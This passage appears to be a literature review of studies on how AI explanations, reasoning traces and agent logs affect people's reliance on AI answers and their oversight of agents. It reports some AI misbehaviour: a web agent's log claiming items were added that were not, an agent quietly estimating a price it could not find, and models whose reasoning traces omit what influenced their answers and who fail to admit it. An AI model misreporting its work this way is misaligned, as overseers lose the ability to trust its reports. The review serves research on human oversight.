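The percentages are the share of answers that workers judged correctly. In speech, the paragraph was worse than the sentence (p < 0.01) and not significantly better than confidence alone. On the screen, the paragraph scored 2.9 points higher than the sentence, but the difference was not significant (the paper gives p < 0.4). The paper still describes longer explanations as improving performance on the screen. There is stronger evidence that the paragraph worked better when people read it than when they heard it (p < 0.01).

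González and colleagues attribute this to the demands of listening. A reader can skip ahead or go back, but a listener has to hold 30 to 40 seconds of speech in memory. More than 85% of readers thought the paragraph was the right length, compared with 30% of listeners. The packed sentence was also less effective than the original, although it took no longer to hear, so the density of information seems to matter as well as the length of the speech.

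Unlike the longer texts in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Workers accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the confidence, 34% when they also heard the sentence, and 30% when they read the paragraph. Half the answers were right, so the accuracy figures imply that workers accepted about 76%, 85% and 85% of right answers in the same three conditions. The experiment didn't test confidence alone on screen, so the difference between the confidence-only and paragraph conditions may partly reflect reading instead of listening.

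The likely reason is that a Wikipedia passage can supply new facts. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, points out that highlighted words in a review cannot do this. The passage is therefore closer to the retrieved evidence used in fact-checking than to a justification written by a model.

The researchers removed cases in which the system was right but its passage did not support the answer. This made the passages look more useful than they would be in practice, because workers could safely reject any answer that the passage did not confirm. With a real system, some of those answers would be right.

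Even so, some passages misled workers. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system wrongly answered Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a passage that described him as a Portuguese priest and didn't mention adoption. Plausible but irrelevant passages like this accounted for 60% to 65% of the cases that frequently misled workers. In most of the others, the passage repeated words from the question. For example, a passage stating that the National League and American League together had 30 teams, with 15 in each, persuaded many people that the National League had 30.

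### Explanations and links, right answers and wrong ones

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a written explanation from the effect of links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes/no or two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta answered four of the eight correctly, and each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, each a single paragraph.

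| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average accuracy over right and wrong answers. People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that had surprising answers and that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

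Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for right answers. Reliance rose by 11 points on right answers and 4.6 points on wrong ones, or about 3 and 1.4 standard errors respectively, by a rough calculation from the percentages.

Participants' ratings are clearer evidence that they could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. This is partly because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, so it wrote persuasive explanations for both right and wrong answers.

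The explanations did not seem to make people think much harder. A typical one was about 80 words, which takes around 20 seconds to read, but people spent only 2 seconds longer on the question when Theta was right and 10 seconds longer when it was wrong. They may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of thinking about the question themselves. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, with the share falling from 71% to 28% when Theta was right.

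Links improved participants' accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Every participant saw all the formats, so an answer without an explanation or link could look suspicious. In comments after the experiment, 28 people said they had rejected answers that lacked an explanation, and 29 said the same about answers that lacked sources. One wrote that "one sentence answers felt incomplete." Explanations may therefore have appeared to help on right answers partly because participants distrusted answers without them, and this benefit might shrink if people used a system that always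 answered briefly.

As in the fact-checking experiments, whether to add an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Adding one to the links raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong, so an explanation improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

### A contradiction in plain view

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One from Theta, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not (p = 0.002).

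The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference. Still, the 69.7% figure means that most people accepted the answer even though the explanation contained enough information to refute it. Longer explanations give a model more opportunities to contradict itself, but the contradictions help readers only if they compare the sentences. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight inconsistencies.

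*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of error with text from GPT-5. Twenty-four professionals judged responses to 15 reasoning problems. In seven responses, the researchers changed only the final conclusion, making it wrong. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant judged the response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

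| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right conclusion | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues present this as possible evidence for medium-length explanations. However, they sorted the 15 existing responses into thirds by word count rather than writing short, medium and long versions of the same response. Each group therefore covered different problems and had only two or three wrong responses on average, so the medium group may have contained the mistakes that were easiest to spot. The result is better evidence that people overlook a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning above it, even in responses of 150 words or fewer.

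### Neutral and persuasive text

Longer explanations are often also more persuasive, so persuasive style could account for some effects that researchers attribute to length. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of explanations while keeping average length and reading difficulty roughly similar. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, they saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, made a decision, and then learned the right answer.

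One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation that was either neutral, in "a persuasive style", or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The neutral texts listed the relevant facts, while the most extreme ones used phrases such as "a beacon of success and prosperity". The researchers used only cases where the model made the same prediction with all three prompts, so differences in the predictions cannot explain the results.

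| | Prediction only | Neutral | Persuasive | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, compared with prediction only | | more (p = 0.03) | possibly more (p < 0.09) | no clear difference |
| People who were more accurate than the AI | 30.0% | 31.2% | 22.5% | 23.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44). With 80 people in each, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The differences in how many people beat the AI were not significant either.

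The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but only the neutral text clearly increased reliance. The propaganda may have been too crude to convince anyone, so this result does not show that skilled persuasion is harmless. Greater reliance did not improve accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and because people who saw only the prediction were better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

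Decisions took longest with the propaganda texts, but the times are hard to compare with those for the prediction alone, because the explanations appeared word by word and the timer started only once the whole text was on the screen. This took about 10 seconds on average for a 160-word text, and people could study the table of facts while they waited. The comparison between the three kinds of text is fairer, and suggests that an extravagant style can slow people down without making them more accurate.

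Unlike the Wikipedia passages, all three kinds of text restated facts from the table, so they gave readers no new evidence. Marusich and colleagues found that the explanations GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote from the same prompts differed in style in broadly similar ways, but they did not test these newer texts on people.

The explanations also contained only arguments for the AI's prediction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation gave both the merits and flaws of the answer.

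## Full reasoning traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Reasoning models write a trace before every answer, so an explanation exists whether or not the user asks for one. Companies differ in how much of the trace they show. Conklin and North (2026) report in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* that OpenAI's developer interface offers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the reasoning text itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether full traces, summaries and other explanations help people recognise wrong answers.

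### Problems people could follow but not solve

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The graduates could follow an argument about such a problem but usually could not solve it. The researchers chose this group because they reasoned that people who can solve a problem don't need the explanation, while people with no background find every explanation equally hard to follow.

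The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five versions of the screen:

- the answer only
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words
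- the answer and an argument of up to 250 words that it was right
- the answer and up to 250 words on each side

Another model wrote the arguments after R1 answered. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. Most of these comparisons change both the type and the amount of explanation. The comparison between the full trace and its summary comes closest to changing only the level of detail.

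| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

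### Did the traces persuade people regardless?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments led people to accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results for traces don't fit this conclusion. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The resulting gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 21 points, as large as the gap for arguments on both sides.

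A separate table in the paper gives slightly different figures for accuracy and recall, which here means the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half the answers were right, these figures imply a rate for wrong answers:

acceptance of wrong answers = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

This puts acceptance of wrong answers at 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604 = 55% with the trace and 0.609 + 1 − 2 × 0.538 = 53% with the answer alone. Even on these figures, the trace raised it by only 2 points. The one-sided argument fits the researchers' description slightly better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points. However, it also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

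*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This measure adds to the confusion because it also depends on how many right answers people accepted. People who saw only the answer accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, so their false trust was 47.3% (52 of 110). People who saw the trace accepted 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so theirs was 41.9% (54 of 129). Their false trust was lower because they accepted more right answers, even though they accepted about as many wrong ones.

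False trust was therefore highest with no explanation, although the researchers write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. They attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped. On problems that people said they could not solve, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone.

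The false trust measure also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the trace.

### What 25 people per group can establish

These results don't show that traces improve accuracy. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on accuracy, compared with the answer alone, runs from about −2 to +17 percentage points. For acceptance of wrong answers, it runs from −14 to +14 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements and many judgements concerned the same four problems. The trace may have persuaded people to accept wrong answers, but the experiment provides no evidence that it did.

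Palod and colleagues also fitted regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems. These compare every other version with the arguments on both sides, so they do not directly compare the trace with the answer alone. Two results on judgements were significant. The odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with both sides (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both sides (p = 0.017). The trace did not differ significantly from both sides in accuracy (p = 0.93), acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or acceptance of right ones (p = 0.07).

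The two significant results are doubtful, because the published intervals are narrower than the amount of data allows. The counts imply 192 yes/no judgements in each of the two groups behind the first result, so the interval around 0.72 should be at least as wide as 0.48 to 1.07, which includes 1 (no difference). By the same reasoning, the second result would also just miss significance. In the paper's simpler comparison, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with both sides than with the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

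### The case against the answer

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so the arguments did not make them more sceptical overall. The arguments may have led them to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, but the sample is too small to be sure.

The arguments against an answer were sometimes uninformative. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 answered correctly. The argument against its answer only listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the calculation wouldn't know whether R1 had made any of them.

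Compared with a one-sided argument, arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right answers by 6. The 2023 fact-checking experiment found a similar trade-off. If the differences are real and carry over to other systems, two-sided arguments give higher overall accuracy than one-sided ones only when the AI is right less than about 64% of the time, and higher accuracy than the full trace only when the AI is right less than about 50% of the time.

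### A larger test of traces and summaries

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 559 people, which gives much more precise estimates. Participants solved ten LSAT-style problems and had to consult an AI chat at least once on each. The researchers chose problems that each of the two models they used got right five times out of ten.

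| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The summaries raised trust (p = 0.011) but not performance. The 95% confidence interval for their effect on the score, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.4 to +0.2 problems out of ten, so a benefit of more than a quarter of a problem is unlikely. This is one of the more informative null results on explanations, because the group was large and the model was the same in both conditions.

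People shown the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either other group, but the trace may not be the cause. GPT-5 does not show its full traces, so the researchers used a smaller model that does, and it may have answered participants' follow-up questions less well. This group was also the only one that had to click a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues wanted people to think first, but some may have tried to work out the answer from the trace and got it wrong. Conklin and North are now comparing ordinary chat with chat that shows raw reasoning, using matched conversations, which should avoid the first problem.

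The full-trace group also overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the group shown only the answer. Its estimates were no higher than the other groups', but the gap was larger because these participants did worse and did not notice. Participants were promised a bonus for guessing their own score correctly, so they had a financial reason to judge their performance carefully but not to improve it.

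About 10% of the full-trace group described the trace as a burden. One person called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to summarise its reasoning. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because people who found the trace too long could skip it.

### Clear and unclear traces

Raw traces can be very long. According to earlier work cited in *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), one small reasoning model wrote more than 15,000 tokens on average for mathematics questions, or roughly 11,000 words. In the *RETRACE* study, 18 participants understood a model's approach better, and with less effort, when they saw its trace as an interactive diagram instead of raw text. The study tested their understanding of the trace but not their decisions about the answer.

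Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate four kinds of text that accompanied answers to questions about the timing of events: R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short, known-correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. Each kind had 25 raters, who each saw five examples.

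| Average rating | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces were the least clear and the most tiring. The paper labels these figures medians, but they look like averages. The researchers report significance tests only for raw traces against verified ones, where the differences were significant on every measure. The questions needed only one or two facts from a passage, so a long trace was mostly unnecessary. People might be more patient with a long trace on a harder problem.

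A clear explanation does not necessarily help people judge an answer. In the false-trust experiment, participants said the raw trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any explanation. Yet they judged answers about as accurately with it as with any other explanation. Their dissatisfaction may even have helped. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 56% judged correctly when they found it helpful.

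Based on the published percentages, people found the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones. For summaries, the numbers were 38 and 34. Readers may therefore take a muddled trace as a sign that the model had difficulty, and a tidy summary may remove that sign. These differences are small enough to be chance, but *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) provides some independent support, since it found that longer traces went with lower accuracy on the same question.

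### Whether a trace describes the model's reasoning

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A trace may not be faithful, even though the model writes it before answering. It is generated text, not a recording of the model's internal computation, and it can leave out things that affected the answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, which then continued as if they had written the hints themselves. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, so traces do influence what models conclude. But when the researchers asked the models about this influence, their replies systematically failed to acknowledge it. Earlier studies that the paper summarises found that models gave biased answers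 without mentioning the bias in their traces, and corrected their own mistakes without comment. A loan officer could therefore read a trace in which every step seems sensible and not learn that the applicant's postcode had affected the answer.

Participants in the false-trust experiment were poor judges of whether an explanation reflected how the model had reached its answer. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, and they said this far less often about the trace. But the argument was written afterwards by a different model that had played no part in reaching the answer.

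By Fok and Weld's standard, an unfaithful trace could still be useful if it let readers check the answer. But the trace is an imperfect check, since a correct trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose correlation between the two.

### Finding a mistake in the steps

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's answers the same and varied the reasoning. Their 68 participants each saw six factual questions with step-by-step reasoning that was either sound or flawed. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning began by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, a significant difference.

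People evidently noticed some of the flaws, but rejecting a correct answer about Miami because of a bad reason makes the decision worse. A closing sentence about certainty had at least as large an effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI wrote that it was confident and 84% when it wrote that it was unsure. Showing the reasons at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed one. Every participant could see reasons, so the experiment can't show whether having them helped.

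People find more mistakes when the steps are easier to inspect. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems and identified any wrong step. Those who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per question on average, while those who stepped through the same reasoning as a diagram detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. Detection rates for interactive text and a version resembling computer code were in between, at 80.6% and 82.5%.

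The interactive versions also summarised the problem and coloured its key numbers, so the diagram may not explain all of their advantage. Nine in ten solutions in the researchers' collection contained a planted error, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how often people would reject sound reasoning. The solutions had only four to seven steps of simple arithmetic, which most adults can check, whereas the high-school graduates judging R1's integrals had a much harder task.

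Adding detail to the steps has been less successful. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people judged solutions to math word problems. Some saw standard reasoning, and others saw much longer reasoning that made each step self-contained and checkable. People found the longer version more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging the solutions and no more likely to correct them. The researchers suggest that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

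## Supervising agents: how much of the record to show

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms and editing files. The record of these steps, like the reasoning trace behind a single answer, can be too long to read. It also includes actions, so a supervisor has to check what the agent did as well as what it concluded. Researchers first studied how much to show supervisors in experiments with robots and unmanned vehicles, before language models could do such work.

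### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), divides what an agent can show into three levels. *Situation awareness* is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The table applies the levels to a hypothetical agent that plans routes for a convoy.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
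|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | "Switch to the eastern road" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Activity reported near the bridge on the main road" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Arrival ten minutes later, 80% likely" |

Each level adds a different type of information, so adding a level changes both the type and the amount. Chen and colleagues thought operators do not always need all three levels. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. Chen and colleagues predicted that more information would increase workload, because operators would have more to read. They did not predict an increase in trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

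In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how much of an agent's reasoning to show. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent recommended changes of route, some of them wrong. Each group had one of three levels of access to the agent's reasoning. To measure *complacency*, meaning accepting the agent's advice without enough checking, the researchers counted how many wrong recommendations people accepted.

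In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route, and seeing the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. But when the researchers added more information that made the choice ambiguous, complacency rose, performance fell and people's trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested alternative, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

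These experiments varied how much people saw, and showing more did not steadily improve results. The harm in the first experiment may have come from the last addition being ambiguous rather than long. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an analysis of eye movements and responses, concludes that people who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. A supervisor can therefore accept bad advice either because there is too little reasoning to check or because there is too much.

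Tests of other military interfaces had better results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes two interfaces based on the three-level model, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. As transparency increased, the teams performed better and people's trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better with more transparency, but the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty.

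More information can make a task feel like less work. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using nine robots to move objects. Every pair tried four displays, which showed no information from the robots, labels on the robots, panels at the edge of the screen, or both labels and panels. People reported the most effort with no information and the least with labels and panels together (p = 0.027 across the four displays), while ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly. Operators without any information had to work out for themselves what the robots were doing, so the result shows that some information saves effort, but not that a long record would.

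Letting operators choose how much to see may not solve the problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose the level worked no better than fixing it. This is a reason for caution about progressive disclosure, which relies on users to ask for detail when they need it.

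### A web agent and its full log

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its log contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

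In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could watch the agent, edit its plan or take over the browser.

Among the runs that finished, the agent got the wrong result in one of nine pizza runs, five of ten recipe runs and ten of 12 aquarium runs. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. The log was also unreliable. In the failed pizza run, it listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

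Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. People missed mistakes with this detailed record, but because everyone had the same log, the study doesn't show whether they would have missed fewer with a shorter one.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

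In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were right, using three kinds of summary:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The **citation summary** gave the answer and a short justification, with links to screenshots.
- The **specification summary** listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

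The full log was always available beside the summary. Each participant used all three kinds, with two wrong answers and one right answer with each kind.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
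| Times people turned to the full log | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The comparison is weak evidence that the specification summary is best. Each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart's mistakes may have been harder to find. Each percentage for wrong answers also rests on just 23 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the 26-point gap between the specification and the flowchart is about 1.8 standard errors. People could also answer that there was not enough information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the citation condition, but for only one in each of the other conditions.

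Even if the advantage is real, the specification may not explain all of it. People took longer with it and went back to the log more often, and some complained that it was hard to relate to what the agent had done. A summary that leaves readers unsure may help because they then check the evidence.

Participants' comments made the flowchart's problem clearer. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical," but a sensible sequence of steps is poor evidence that the agent carried out each one correctly.

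Participants liked the full log least overall. But when eight of them ranked the formats by how well they would support checking, the log came first on average, ahead of the specification. They seem to have wanted the detail available, even though they didn't want to read it.

### A new interface with the log underneath

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the whole log and added a specification of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. People could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. The study therefore compared the full log with and without the specification, and did not test a shorter log.

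Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a mistake | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
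| Confidence after missing a mistake (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers report no meaningful effect on accuracy (*g* = 0.18, 95% CI −0.52 to 0.94). The slight difference came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. People caught the same number of mistakes with either interface, but the study had so few judgements that it could have missed a large difference.

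When people caught a mistake, they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65). This is the study's main positive result, but the interval for *g* runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the result is also compatible with no improvement.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. People who missed a mistake were more confident with the new interface (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary log, they were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both. This comparison rests on only 11 missed mistakes per interface, but if it holds up, people using the new interface lost a useful sign that an answer might be wrong.

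The green ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers suggest. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the guide showed a tick even when the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A reader could mistake the ticks for an independent check of the agent's claims.

### Too long to read, or too short to show the mistake

The aquarium task shows why shortening a log is difficult. An accurate summary might be "looked up daily and annual prices, then calculated the saving for four visits." That plan is sound, so the summary wouldn't make a reader suspicious. The mistake is in one step, where the agent estimated a price it couldn't find. The full log includes that step, but few people will read through all the others to find it.

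A list of assumptions can be short and still revealing. "Estimated the youth ticket price", for example, is only five words. But someone or something has to recognise that this assumption matters. The researchers selected the assumptions themselves, and an automatic system might leave out the important one. When some participants saw a list with few or no assumptions, they suspected that important ones were missing.

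A record of actions also doesn't directly show what the agent failed to do. In most of the recipe runs that went wrong, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. A supervisor can notice this only if they know what the page contained, so participants wanted to see where the agent had not looked and what it had failed to find.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. Before reviewing each answer in the second study, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. These estimates averaged 7.1 to 7.7 minutes across the three sets of tasks, while reviewing took 6.5 to 8.7 minutes. Thinking aloud and writing reasons slowed the reviews. Still, if checking an agent's work takes as long as doing it, the cost-benefit theory from the maze experiments predicts that people will often accept the answer unchecked.

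People can instead check while the agent is working. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but participants mostly found the traces impossible to follow. The researchers then built a side panel that showed decisions the agent had made without asking and suggested other directions to explore. The 16 people who tested it felt more involved and noticed things they had forgotten to specify, but reported more mental workload.

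### Approving a spreadsheet step by step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, went further by building Pista, an agent that pauses for the user whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows what it did and why, along with the formula and cells involved. The user can ask questions, correct that step, or create a second version from that point and compare the two.

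Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with Pista and another with a basic version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five scored parts.

| | Basic agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Average length of a prompt | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |
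| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

To measure understanding, the researchers asked people to explain what the agent had done and why. They counted statements that described a step, explained how a change worked, named a formula, identified a mistake or gave a specific cell or value. People made significantly more of these statements after using Pista (p = 0.015). But Pista had displayed the steps and formulas one at a time, so people had more to repeat. As in the music recommender study, some of the statements counted came from the explanation itself.

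Better explanations did not clearly lead to better spreadsheets. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in task success runs from about −0.23 to +0.29, so Pista could have raised or lowered success by a whole part of the task. The paper concludes that users caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. That conclusion is based mainly on participants' interviews, because the paper reports no significant difference in the number of problems detected, which includes problems the software flagged.

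Control seems to have mattered at least as much as detail. In the interaction logs, 15 of the 16 participants used branching to explore alternatives, ten used the step explanations, and only six used the display of formulas and cell ranges. Participants' corrections were shorter because they could refer to one step instead of describing the whole task again. Pista combined more information with pauses and editing, so the study cannot show the effect of the information alone. Testing a version that displayed the same steps without stopping would separate the effect of information from that of control.

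Being present for each step can also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough." Sabouri and colleagues interpret the greater trust as a sign that people's reliance was better calibrated, but they did not compare how often people accepted correct and incorrect steps.

### When the code looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined where checking fails. The study kept the interface the same and varied whether the agent's mistake was visible, so it did not directly test how much explanation to show, but it does show what people do with a record they are free to inspect.

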